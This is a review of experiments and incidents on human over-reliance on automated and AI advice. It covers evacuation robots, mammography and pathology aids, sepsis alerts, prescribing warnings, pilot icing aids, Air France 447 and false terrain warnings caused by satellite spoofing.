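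Hong Yeon-ju (2026), writing for the Korean news site Insight, reports that about 300 students took part. In the fire, they smelled smoke from a device around their necks and felt hot air from a heater. In the shooting, they heard screams and breaking glass. The robot had already taken two wrong turns and acknowledged them. When it announced an emergency and asked people to follow, 59% went past a safe exit or hiding place towards the flames or gunfire. The figure was 69% for a humanoid robot and 49% for one that looked less human.

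When the robot switched itself off instead, every participant fled to safety or hid. This comparison makes the result much more informative than the earlier Georgia Tech experiment, because it shows that people could find a safe response on their own and that the robot's guidance led many of them away from it. The AI advantage in this simulation was as low as possible, since the unaided response was always safe and the advice was always dangerous.

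Participants might have followed the robot because they thought the game required it. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues tried to prevent this. In *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*, they explain that participants first toured another virtual building, where the robot told them they could go anywhere and let them explore for two minutes. The robot also told them they could leave by any visible exit. During the shooting, other characters fled through nearby exits in plain view.

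The comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of danger. Every participant whose robot kept working faced an emergency, so there is no rate from a calm setting to compare with the 59%. The danger was the same for both robots, so the gap between them also shows how much people's willingness to follow a robot depends on its design. Hong reports that people who liked the robot more were more likely to follow it.

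### Does danger itself raise deference?

Two online experiments came closer to varying the stakes, and gave the opposite result. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) had people find their way out of two simulated mazes and choose before each one whether to use a guide robot. In one experiment, 106 people stood to lose a $1 bonus if they were slow. In the other, 129 people had 60 seconds to escape an emergency and "survive". The robot led people straight to the exit, took a long detour or stopped somewhere other than the exit, and it behaved the same way in the second maze as in the first.

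| | Chose the robot for the first maze | Chose it again after good guidance | Chose it again after bad guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money at stake | 85% | 83% | 70% |
| Simulated emergency | 70% | 97% | About 50% |

Fewer people accepted a robot guide when their simulated survival depended on it than when money was at stake, and many explained that they did not want to put their lives in the hands of a machine. People were more likely to use the robot again after good guidance than after bad, by 13 percentage points when money was at stake and by about 47 points in the emergency. Since a robot that failed once always failed again, this stronger response made people in the emergency better at avoiding faulty advice.

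The two experiments differed in other ways. The emergency robot had arms and signs, and the instructions gave different examples of what could happen with and without the robot. Some people in the money version kept using a bad robot out of curiosity. In the emergency version, a bad guide could lead to a simulated death, which made its failure hard to overlook. Robinette and colleagues also note that people safe at home are unlikely to feel the fear of a real emergency.

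*The Development of Overtrust* suggests that this lack of fear explains why people abandoned the faulty robot online but followed it through real smoke. People who feel endangered may want to hand responsibility to someone or something else. The Georgia Tech researchers suggested that their robot had become an authority figure under time pressure. Hong reports the Merced team's explanation that severe stress narrows attention and strengthens the urge to lean on others, including a machine that seems friendly.

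These explanations are plausible, but fear was only one of many differences between the online and physical experiments. Online participants had to choose explicitly whether to use the robot, just after seeing whether it had got them out. In the building, the robot was physically present and already pointing, it had made its earlier mistakes on the way to a meeting room, and people had to decide at once. Having to make an explicit choice after a clear failure could have made online participants more cautious even if both groups were equally afraid.

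UC Merced's *Study* (2024) describes an experiment in which participants made simulated life-or-death decisions. About two-thirds changed their minds when a robot disagreed with them, even though the researchers had warned them that its abilities were limited. The robot's advice was in fact random. Because the experiment didn't include the same decisions at lower stakes, it can't show whether the prospect of killing someone made people more or less willing to defer.

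A clearer test would assign people to walk through the same building in calm or emergency conditions, with a reliable or faulty robot, and compare how often they follow it.

Such a test would still have to establish whether robots make more mistakes in emergencies. At Georgia Tech a hidden researcher steered the robot, and in the online mazes the robot followed a preset route, so neither the smoke nor the countdown could affect its accuracy. A robot navigating a real fire on its own might see poorly through smoke or rely on a map that shows a blocked corridor as open. It would then make more errors when people are least able to check its directions.

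## Do clinicians lean on AI most where it is weakest?

In the early mammography studies, the software made its own mistakes on real cancers, whereas a person steered the robot in the smoke. Biopsies or later screening rounds established the correct diagnoses. These studies therefore come closer to testing whether people rely on a machine most where it fails.

The software in these studies, R2 ImageChecker, analysed a digitised mammogram and placed marks, called prompts, on areas that might contain an abnormality, but it did not give a diagnosis. Readers (the clinicians who examine the images) were told to study the films first, then look at the prompts and return to any marked area before deciding whether to recall the woman for further tests. ImageChecker marked around 90% of cancers in an early evaluation. It also placed about two prompts on the average case, most of which were false alarms.

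A reader can inspect and dismiss a false prompt but has nothing to check when a prompt is missing. If the reader is unsure about a faint shadow, they may take the missing prompt as a second opinion that the shadow is harmless, even though the aid is not designed to judge that.

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, followed up a British trial in which the computer aid had missed too few cancers for them to study its failures. They assembled 60 cases, including 30 cancers, 20 of which the aid had failed to mark. That was about twice the share it had missed in the trial, but they made the set resemble the earlier sets so that readers wouldn't notice. Twenty readers examined the cases with the aid and recalled only 52% of the cancers.

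The cancers might have been very hard to see, so the researchers showed the same cases to 19 other readers without prompts. These readers recalled significantly more of the cancers, and the gap was widest for those the aid had failed to mark. The researchers couldn't assign readers to the two groups at random, because they planned the second study only after seeing the results of the first. But 12 of the 20 aided readers were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 unaided readers, so better qualifications in the unaided group probably don't explain the gap. All 20 aided readers had used the software in the trial, where it missed far fewer cancers, so they may have trusted it more than its performance on these cases justified.

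The trial had found no significant average effect of the aid. Its 50 readers each examined 180 cases, including 60 cancers, once with prompts and once without. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) reanalysed the data in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* to see whether opposite effects had cancelled out in this average. They scored each cancer's difficulty as the share of readers who missed it without prompts. They scored each reader's ability to discriminate as the share of cancers the reader recalled minus the share of healthy cases the reader recalled.

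The aid raised sensitivity (the share of cancers recalled) by 0.016 for the 44 less discriminating readers on the 45 easier cancers, most of which it had marked. That is roughly 32 more cancers recalled in 1,980 readings. For the six most discriminating readers, it lowered sensitivity by 0.145 on the 15 harder cancers, or roughly 13 fewer recalled in 90 readings.

The software tended to miss the cancers that people also missed, so the losses came where it was weakest. The best readers probably lost most because they would have found more of the faint cancers on their own. The software could not make a reader miss a cancer they would have overlooked anyway.

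But the analysis was exploratory. Povyakalo and colleagues used a stepwise procedure to choose the terms of their statistical model, and they drew the lines between easy and hard cancers, and between better and worse readers, after seeing where the effect changed. The six readers with the best unaided scores also probably included some who were lucky that day and would have done worse on another reading, with or without the software. The researchers doubt that this mattered, because the correlation between readers' ability scores and their sensitivity was not statistically significant, but it only narrowly missed the threshold.

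Modern systems have a much better record in screening. Sánchez describes the MASAI trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two people. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading. It was also followed by slightly fewer cancers between screening rounds, 1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76, though that difference could be due to chance. If readers had often missed cancers because the AI gave no warning, this rate should have been higher with AI support. Misplaced reassurance could still have harmed a small group of women with unusual cancers without changing these averages.

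### Errors that researchers planted

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists at three levels of experience read mammograms alongside AI-suggested BI-RADS categories, some of them wrong. BI-RADS is a standard rating of how suspicious a breast image looks. According to the summary in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026), accuracy fell sharply at all three levels when the suggestion was wrong, and inexperienced radiologists were the most biased.

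This is good evidence of overreliance, even among experts. But because the experimenters chose which suggestions were wrong, it can't show whether reliance and an AI's own errors rise together.

Dusunceli Atman and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 15 fictional breast-imaging cases that ChatGPT wrote and two radiologists checked. Each case included an AI estimate of cancer risk that was either reasonable or deliberately wrong by at least 33 percentage points. Twenty trainee radiologists read the reports without any images, then chose a BI-RADS category and recommended what to do next.

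| | Correct plan with a reasonable estimate | Correct plan with a wrong estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Early trainees, all cases | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Early trainees, malignant cases | 92.0% | 48.0% |
| Advanced trainees, all cases | 90.7% | 89.3% |
| Advanced trainees, malignant cases | 88.0% | 96.0% |

Some trainees interpreted the findings correctly but still recommended the wrong plan. When the AI's estimate was wrong but the trainee chose the right category, the plan matched the AI's error 19.4% of the time, or in about 18 decisions. A trainee might rate a lump as suspicious, then suggest a follow-up scan instead of a biopsy because the AI put the risk low. A study that recorded only the categories would have counted these decisions as successes. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues think the trainees were handing over responsibility for the decision. But no one judged the cases without an AI estimate,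 so some trainees might have chosen the same plans on their own.

The odds that trainees followed a wrong AI estimate were about twice as high on intermediate cases, where the right answer is least obvious, as on malignant ones. With only 20 trainees, however, the plausible range ran from slightly lower odds to five times higher, so the experiment does not establish whether difficulty affects deference.

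In a larger experiment, clinicians were more cautious on hard cases but worse at telling correct AI recommendations from wrong ones. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) asked 59 nurses and nine physicians to judge 21 short cases each. The AI's recommendation was wrong in 11 of the cases. Participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations and rejected about a sixth of the correct ones.

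The clinicians also rated their trust in each recommendation on a seven-point scale. Their trust was about half a point lower on cases they considered harder. But in an exploratory analysis, the difference in trust between correct and wrong recommendations was also about a third of a point smaller on those cases. Clinicians may therefore have been warier of all the advice on harder cases, but worse at telling which of it was wrong.

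These are ratings of trust, and the paper doesn't report how acceptance changed with difficulty. Participants rated each case's difficulty on the same screen that showed the recommendation, so a wrong recommendation could have made a case seem harder.

### A pathology model's own mistakes

In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025) used a working model and did not alter its errors. Eight pathologists examined 115 slides of tissue from the larynx, once alone and once with the model, at least two weeks apart. The model sorted each slide into one of four grades, from normal tissue to invasive cancer, and gave a confidence score. Two other experts had already agreed on the correct grades.

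The model helped on average. The slides included 39 invasive cancers, and the eight pathologists made 312 readings of them. They missed the cancer in about 54 of these readings when working alone and in 35 with the model.

The model missed six of the 39 cancers. All six had low confidence scores and appeared on difficult slides, such as those showing tissue cut at an angle, crushed tissue, or a cancer growing beneath a normal-looking surface. Pathologists who saw the model's wrong answer missed these cancers in 19 of 48 readings, or 40%. Their miss rate was about 6% on the cancers that the model identified.

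These slides were hard for people too, so the wrong advice probably doesn't explain the whole gap. When working alone, the same pathologist had missed the cancer in 14 of the 19 readings and found it in five. Some of those five may reflect ordinary inconsistency, since pathologists don't always give the same slide the same grade twice.

In the other 29 of the 48 readings, the pathologists found a cancer that the model had missed. On the cancer slides, they were therefore much more likely to accept a correct answer than a wrong one. Their ability to tell the two apart limited the harm from the model's errors, but it was weakest on the few slides that both the pathologists and the model found hard.

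On slides where the model's confidence was high, using it raised pathologists' agreement with the expert grades from 0.73 to 0.81, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On slides where its confidence was low, agreement was 0.52 without the model and 0.53 with it. The published results don't show whether pathologists discounted the model's advice on those slides or followed it and did no better than on their own.

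Two of the less experienced pathologists accepted badly wrong grades, calling an invasive cancer normal or only mildly abnormal. A specialist also missed a cancer, but rejected the model's mild grade and chose a more serious one. Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues conclude that less experienced staff ignored the confidence scores, and suggest a pop-up warning on low-confidence slides. The comparison rests on a handful of readings, but the planted-error experiments also found that more experienced people were misled less.

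In the mammography reanalysis, by contrast, the most able readers lost the most. Both patterns can be true because experienced clinicians know enough to reject more of the wrong advice, but they also start with more correct answers that wrong advice could make them abandon.

### When sepsis models lose accuracy

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the patient's organs, and early treatment saves lives. Many American hospitals use a model from the records company Epic that scores every patient's risk of sepsis several times an hour and alerts staff when the score is high. The alert is most useful before a clinician has recognised the illness.

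Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested how well the model's first version worked at that stage. They used records of 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. They took the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that a clinician suspected sepsis. The AUROC in the table is the chance that a patient with sepsis had a higher score than a patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

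| Scores included | AUROC | Sepsis patients flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before clinicians ordered tests or treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before clinicians acted, a flagged patient was about as likely to have sepsis as any patient in the hospital. Much of the model's apparent accuracy came from the clinicians' own decisions. Antibiotic orders were among its inputs, so a doctor who suspected sepsis and prescribed antibiotics could raise the score. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered a test or treatment before the patient met the formal criteria. The model also had less data early in a stay, which would make any prediction harder.

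The first version was therefore least accurate when staff had not yet noticed the illness and had little evidence of their own to check an alert against. Deference could plausibly rise with error in that setting, but Kamran and colleagues measured only the accuracy of the scores, not how clinicians responded to them.

The newer version has much less of this weakness. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92 before patients met the criteria and only slightly lower, 0.80 to 0.90, before clinicians showed signs of recognising sepsis. But as of August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

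Alerts from the newer version are still usually false. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Acting on such an alert is not necessarily overreliance, because the first step may be a quick check. A nurse who visits four to eight patients to find one with sepsis may be using the time well. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found that sepsis alerts were associated with a 19% lower risk of death.

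The newer model also performs worse for some patients than others. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on 198,494 visits to hospitals in Massachusetts. Under the sepsis definition used to train the model, the AUROC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 for scores from only the period before the first lactate test. Among emergency patients, it was 0.95 for those whom triage staff rated less urgent and 0.74 for those who needed immediate care.

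That drop means the model was worse at ranking the most urgent patients against one another. Its alerts were still more likely to be right in that group, because about 18% of those patients had sepsis, compared with 0.1% in the less urgent group. A study of how reliance varies with accuracy would have to choose between these two measures of accuracy, and the choice could reverse the direction of the link. Dutta and colleagues couldn't measure reliance because the hospitals hid the scores from clinicians.

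#### Alerts in the early pandemic

COVID-19 changed the mix of hospital patients within weeks, and many of the new patients had signs that resemble sepsis. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared alerts from the first version of the sepsis model in the three weeks before and after each health system's first case. The share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. The total number of alerts rose by 43%, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients.

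Nurses at the University of Michigan complained that the model was alerting too often, and the hospital paused the alerts between three and four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. If the model had become less accurate, then reliance fell as errors rose, but the study did not measure accuracy. Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and many of the extra alerts may have been correct. The study also didn't record how staff responded to individual alerts before the pause.

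None of these sepsis studies measured both the model's accuracy and how much clinicians relied on it, so they show where deference would be dangerous but not whether clinicians defer there.

### Alerts that clinicians ignore

Clinicians pull back from automated advice most clearly when it comes as alerts. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) analysed three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders, such as prompts to offer a vaccine, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies.

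Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept reminders for each additional reminder they received per visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats. The number of patients or visits a clinician had in a year made no clear difference, but yearly totals don't show how rushed a clinician was at a given moment, so this is weak evidence about time pressure. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, however, named time pressure and information overload as causes of alert fatigue, and described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared at the wrong moment.

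Ancker and colleagues did not know which alerts were right, and treated repetition as a rough sign that an alert carried little information. If that is a fair measure, clinicians followed worse alerts less often, the reverse of the suspected link. But a repeated reminder about an overdue vaccination may be correct every time, and a clinician may ignore it because they are tired of it, not because they think it is wrong.

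The clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug warnings. People who dismiss nearly every warning will rarely follow one, whether it is right or wrong. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of research on wearable monitors, similarly reports that frequent false alarms led staff to ignore alarms in general, including some that could have signalled that a patient was getting worse.

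Ignoring alerts also gives no protection when a system fails to raise one. A doctor who clicks past dozens of trivial warnings may still assume that a dangerous prescription would have triggered one. The same clinician can therefore underuse warnings and rely too much on their absence. A hospital that tracks only how often staff override alerts won't detect the overreliance.

#### Wrong alerts and missing alerts in prescribing

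Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, measured both kinds of mistake. They asked 120 medical students in their final two years to prescribe for nine fictional patients. Each list of medicines contained one that was dangerous for that patient. For three patients, the computer warned about it. For another three, it failed to warn about the dangerous medicine and falsely warned about a safe one. For the last three, the students had no automated checks. The researchers told the students that alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should check a drug reference built into the system.

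Correct alerts cut the rate at which students missed the dangerous medicine from 49% with no automated checks to 8%. The researchers also varied how complex the cases were and interrupted some of them with a dose calculation.

| Type of case | Missed the danger with no automated checks | Missed it when the system failed to warn | Withheld a safe medicine after a false warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 45.8% | 79.2% | 69.2% |
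| Simple, with an interruption | 54.8% | 79.3% | 59.5% |
| Complex | 48.3% | 75.0% | 64.2% |

Students made many more mistakes with faulty support than with none, but neither complexity nor interruption clearly widened that gap. With faulty support, both kinds of mistake were slightly less common in complex cases than in simple ones, though these differences could be due to chance. If complexity makes people rely more on a computer, this experiment should have shown some sign of it, but it didn't.

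The test of complexity was weak, however. Complex cases listed eight medicines instead of three and gave more facts about the patient, but students without automated checks missed the danger about as often as in simple cases, so the extra details had not made it harder to find. The interruptions may also have been too easy to recover from, because half-finished prescriptions stayed on the screen. Finally, the researchers had planted the errors, so the system's accuracy did not vary with complexity.

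An earlier experiment avoids the first of these problems. Goddard and colleagues (2014) asked general practitioners what they would prescribe in cases that a panel had graded by difficulty, then showed them computer advice that was sometimes wrong. Lyell and colleagues report that the doctors' unaided accuracy differed between medium and difficult cases, but difficulty had no effect on how often wrong advice led them into error. As with the hurried pathologists, though, the doctors had fewer correct answers to abandon on difficult cases, so the same number of harmful switches could mean a higher rate.

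## What do pilots do when cockpit automation errs in unfamiliar conditions?

*Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection under Time Pressure and Uncertainty* (Sarter and Schroeder, 2001) used a flight simulator to compare two ways of advising pilots whose aircraft was collecting ice. Wrong advice did more harm when the conditions were unfamiliar, whereas harder cases did not clearly make the prescribers more likely to follow wrong advice.

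### Why the location of the ice matters

A wing stalls when air stops flowing smoothly over it and it loses lift, and ice makes this happen sooner. The pilot recovers by pushing the controls forward to lower the nose. Ice can also stall the tailplane, the small horizontal wing at the back that normally pushes down and keeps the nose from dropping. The nose can then drop abruptly, and according to AOPA, an American pilots' association, the control yoke can jerk out of the pilot's hands and slam forward. In that case the pilot has to pull back. Either response makes things worse if the pilot has misjudged where the ice is.

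Most pilots have little experience of tail stalls. According to Flying's *Ice-Contaminated Tailplane Can Bring About Deadly Consequences*, only a few types of aircraft, mostly twin turboprops, are prone to them. Crews also can't always see the tail. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) reports a survey of regional airline pilots in which 93% of respondents said they relied mainly on visual checks to detect ice, though only 386 of the 6,407 pilots contacted replied. Few respondents mentioned other clues, such as a loss of airspeed. An autopilot can hide some of those clues by correcting for the ice until it no longer can.

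In 2009, a Colgan Air turboprop crashed near Buffalo, New York, after its crew responded wrongly to an approaching stall. It was an ordinary wing stall, but the captain pulled back on the controls, and the first officer moved the flaps without being told to. Aviation Week's *Instruction Needed For Tail Plane Icing, Part 2* observes that the captain acted as if a tail stall were coming. Nobody can be sure what the captain was thinking, and no automated aid had suggested this response.

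### The cost of wrong icing advice

Sarter worked on a project to build a system that would detect ice from changes in how the aircraft flew. To find out how such a system should advise pilots, the researchers randomly assigned 27 commercial pilots to three groups of nine. The first group had no aid. The second had a status display, which showed whether the ice was on the wing or the tail and left the response to the pilot. The third had a command display, which recommended a response.

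Each pilot flew 20 simulated landing approaches, eight with wing ice, eight with tail ice and four with no ice. The simulator moved and reproduced the shaking that ice can cause in the airframe or the controls, which gave pilots some evidence independent of the aids. The aids were right 70% of the time. The researchers also varied how familiar the icing condition was, when the ice appeared and whether the autopilot was on.

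Both displays helped when they were accurate and did harm when they were not. Bragg and colleagues report that pilots stalled 30% of the time without an aid, 18% with accurate information and 89% with inaccurate information. These percentages don't separate the two displays, but Sarter and Schroeder found that inaccurate information was especially harmful with the command display and in unfamiliar icing.

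Accurate advice thus lowered the stall rate by 12 percentage points, while wrong advice raised it by 59. An aid that was right 70% of the time would produce stalls at a rate of

0.7 × 18% + 0.3 × 89% ≈ 39%,

which is worse than the 30% without it. If the two stall rates stayed the same, the aid would have to be right about 83% of the time just to break even. The real threshold might be higher, because pilots would probably follow a more reliable aid more readily and so suffer more from each of its errors.

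Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, attribute the damage mainly to pilots following the aid even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. This is automation bias, not just overreliance. Pilots who obey a command skip the step of working out what to do. A status display still requires that step, which may give them time to notice that the aircraft isn't behaving as the display implies.

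But wrong commands don't always do more harm than wrong diagnoses. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment on military command decisions that agreed with the icing result, whereas in another, on process control, people spent longer checking a diagnosis when the system would act on it unless they objected. When Manzey's team compared three aids in a study of 56 engineering students, automation bias appeared regardless of how much of the work the aid did.

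Command displays may be worth using in an emergency even if they are riskier. Bragg and colleagues suggest a command display when a pilot must respond at once, as in a stall, and a status display when there is more time or a wrong action would be very dangerous. Sarter and Schroeder prefer status displays in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. The two recommendations conflict for a tail stall close to the ground, where the pilot has almost no time and the wrong action could be fatal.

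#### Did pilots defer more in unfamiliar icing?

Wrong advice from the aid can lead to more stalls in unfamiliar icing than in familiar icing even if pilots follow it no more often. Suppose pilots follow wrong advice on 60% of approaches in both conditions. In familiar icing, half of those who follow it feel the aircraft responding badly and recover, so 30% of approaches end in a stall. In unfamiliar icing, only one in six recovers, so 50% end in a stall.

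The gap in pilots' performance between accurate and inaccurate advice could also be wider in unfamiliar icing even if wrong advice did no extra harm there, because accurate advice probably helps most when pilots don't know what to do. To measure deference, researchers would need to record what each pilot intended to do before the display appeared, which would be difficult in an aircraft that is about to stall.

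The researchers also decided when the aid would be wrong, so the experiment couldn't show whether a working system would make more errors in unfamiliar icing. The project's engineering tests suggest some conditions in which it might. The prototype's neural network estimated the severity of the ice almost perfectly in simulation, but mainly because the simulation included a very accurate model of the forces on the control surfaces. On a test flight in real ice, turbulence appeared to distort the measurements and make the ice's effect look larger than it was. Simulations also showed that atmospheric waves with crests 8 to 24 kilometres apart can reduce an aircraft's performance in much the same way as ice.

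Turbulence may also make it harder for a pilot to feel the shaking that ice causes. If so, a working aid would make more errors just when pilots had less evidence to correct it with. This could plausibly lead pilots to defer more when the aid is less accurate, but the project had not yet tested pilots with the prototype in such weather. In 2006, a further trial tested a live display of an icing aid's confidence, which could warn pilots of such a drop in accuracy.

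### Failures that nobody notices

Pilots may also miss an automation failure because they have stopped checking, which researchers call complacency. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence of its effect on performance.

Forty people flew a simple flight simulation on a personal computer in four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine looked for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share alternated between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability were much worse at catching its failures than people whose routine varied. When monitoring was the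 only task, people caught the failures very efficiently, regardless of the routine's reliability.

People therefore stopped checking properly when they had other work and the automation behaved consistently. The 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey also linked complacency to competing tasks. An emergency often gives a cockpit crew several jobs at once. A pilot who is talking to air traffic control and looking up a checklist has less attention for an instrument that the automation is supposed to monitor.

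The result also suggests that a varying error rate can protect people, provided they experience the variation. Participants with the changing routine used a less reliable version of it in every other ten-minute period, but an airline pilot may fly for years before meeting weather in which a particular system fails. The experiment didn't test a routine that worked well for a long time and then deteriorated, which would be closer to the pilot's situation.

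Complacency can also explain why people follow explicit advice that is wrong. Manzey and colleagues describe two earlier studies in which people supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When the system broke down, an aid gave a diagnosis, which people could check by opening the relevant readings. In one study, 21% of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis, and in the other, 75% did. Most had not checked it fully. Participants who had seen the aid fail during training checked more.

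Checking didn't always prevent errors, though. In their own experiments, Manzey and colleagues found that some people looked up the contradictory readings and then discounted them, while others seemed to look at the readings without taking them in. The icing pilots may have made one of these mistakes, since they could feel the aircraft shake without having to look anything up. Requiring a pilot to look at another instrument would not help with either mistake.

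### When the autopilot disconnects

Some automation shuts off when its inputs become unreliable and it is likely to be wrong, which prevents people from following its errors. This form of abstention occurred on Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009.

*Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air accident investigators BEA, describes a crash that killed all 228 people on board. At 2:10:05, about eight minutes after the captain had left the cockpit to two co-pilots, the speed readings became incorrect, probably because ice crystals had blocked the pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected. The co-pilots made control inputs that destabilised the aircraft, and they did not connect the loss of airspeed readings with the procedure for it. By the time the captain returned, about a minute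 and a half later, the aircraft was in a stall. It hit the sea at 2:14:28.

The Flight Safety Foundation notes that the flight control system reacted as its designers intended. It rejected the inconsistent airspeed data, disconnected the autopilot and automatic thrust, and switched to a mode with fewer protections against leaving the range of safe flight. Oversight is supposed to reduce reliance on automation when errors become more likely, and here reliance on the autopilot dropped to zero as soon as its inputs became unreliable. But the crew hadn't chosen to stop relying on it, and they had no time to prepare.

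Withdrawing the automation helps only if the crew can then do better without it, and the pilots were also handed control when they were least able to use it. Ice had left both them and the autopilot without reliable airspeed data. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, neither co-pilot had been trained to fly the aircraft by hand at high altitude or with unreliable speed readings. Years of flying with a dependable autopilot would have given them few chances to learn.

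The crew also failed to respond to a correct warning. The stall alarm sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but they never diagnosed the stall. They may have been too overloaded to take the alarm in, or they may have disbelieved it, with some reason, since the system had just given false speeds. BEA's summary of the causes attributes the accident to the missed diagnosis, not to distrust. AVweb's account likewise mentions a breakdown in cooperation and a loss of "cognitive control".

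Flight 447 shows how severely a sudden loss of automation can disrupt a crew, but an accident report can't establish how often such handovers fail. BEA also studied other flights on which A330s and similar A340s temporarily lost reliable speed readings in cruise, so the same fault doesn't always end in a crash.

### False terrain warnings

Interference with satellite navigation repeatedly exposes crews to a warning system that is wrong. Jamming blocks the satellite signals, while spoofing replaces them with false ones that make the aircraft's equipment calculate the wrong position. The European Union's aviation safety agency described such interference in March 2026 as regular, particularly on the edge of conflict zones (EASA, 2026).

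The affected systems include the terrain warning system, which is meant to stop crews from flying a working aircraft into the ground. IFALPA (2025), the international pilots' federation, explains that the warning system's forward-looking functions use the satellite position directly. A false position can therefore set off a warning when no high ground is near, or prevent one when the aircraft is heading towards a mountain. Some navigation systems use the false position even when their other sources are still accurate, so the map may match the mistaken warning.

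Some crews obey false warnings. EASA's *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026), a July safety bulletin, reports false "PULL UP" alerts in every phase of flight from cruise to landing. Some led to steep climbs that crews had not coordinated with air traffic control. Such a climb could take an aircraft into another's path, and terrain warnings take priority over traffic alerts. EASA considers spoofing more dangerous than jamming because crews may not notice it straight away. The cockpit has no indicator showing which kind of interference is occurring.

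Other crews have learned to discount the warnings. CANSO's *GNSS Spoofing and Jamming* (2024), a presentation from an air traffic management industry group, reports that pilots are losing trust in their systems and that people are deliberately switching off terrain warnings to avoid false alarms. A presentation by the American aviation regulator, the FAA (2024), explains that pilots learn to trust their instruments and follow standard procedures. When a false warning keeps repeating, they can't mute it or turn it down, so they must either ignore it or carry out a mandatory evasive manoeuvre. The FAA warns that the resulting workload and desensitisation could contribute to an accident.

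The regulator has since produced a guide for crews, which it updated in March 2026. RNT Foundation's *Updated GNSS Interference Resource Guide* summarises the possible effects on pilots, which include mistrust of cockpit systems and delayed or inaccurate responses to alerts. These documents report incidents and concerns, but not how many false warnings crews received or how many they obeyed, so we can't tell whether the rate at which crews obey warnings has fallen as much as it should have.

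How far deference should fall depends on the harm each mistake would cause. Suppose that ignoring a true warning is 1,000 times as harmful as obeying a false one. Obeying is the better choice whenever more than about one warning in 1,000 is true. A crew cruising far above any mountain can safely ignore a terrain warning because they can be sure it is false. A crew descending through cloud towards an airport among mountains usually can't be sure, so even a very unreliable warning may be worth obeying.

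Pilots seem to take this difference in consequences into account. In *An Examination of Pilot-Reported Trust and Response to Information Conflicts*, 108 pilots described times when two sources in the cockpit had disagreed, most often about the weather. Most had trusted and acted on the certified system built into the aircraft rather than an uncertified application on a tablet, partly because the certified system showed the greater hazard. This habit is usually prudent, but it could lead a pilot to obey a false terrain warning, which also comes from a certified system and shows the greater hazard.

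Errors can continue after an aircraft leaves a conflict zone, so distrusting the warnings only near those zones isn't always enough. EASA notes that the aircraft's position data can remain misleading after it leaves the affected area, including during the approach to landing. CANSO adds that some equipment doesn't recover until engineers replace it. A crew may therefore get a false warning hours after the interference, or ignore a true one because of errors earlier in the flight.

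### Followed, unnoticed and distrusted

The icing pilots acted on wrong advice, while participants in the monitoring experiment missed failures because they had stopped looking for them. Either behaviour lets more errors through when the automation gets worse, even if people rely on it no more than before. Crews who discount terrain warnings where the system makes more errors follow fewer of those errors, so deference and error covary negatively. But these crews may also ignore a warning that would have saved them.

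| | Automation | Crew or operator | What an audit of followed errors would find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icing aid | Gives wrong advice | Acts on it despite contrary evidence | The errors, if it also records what the right response was |
| Monitoring routine | Misses a malfunction | Doesn't check | Little, because nobody took any action |
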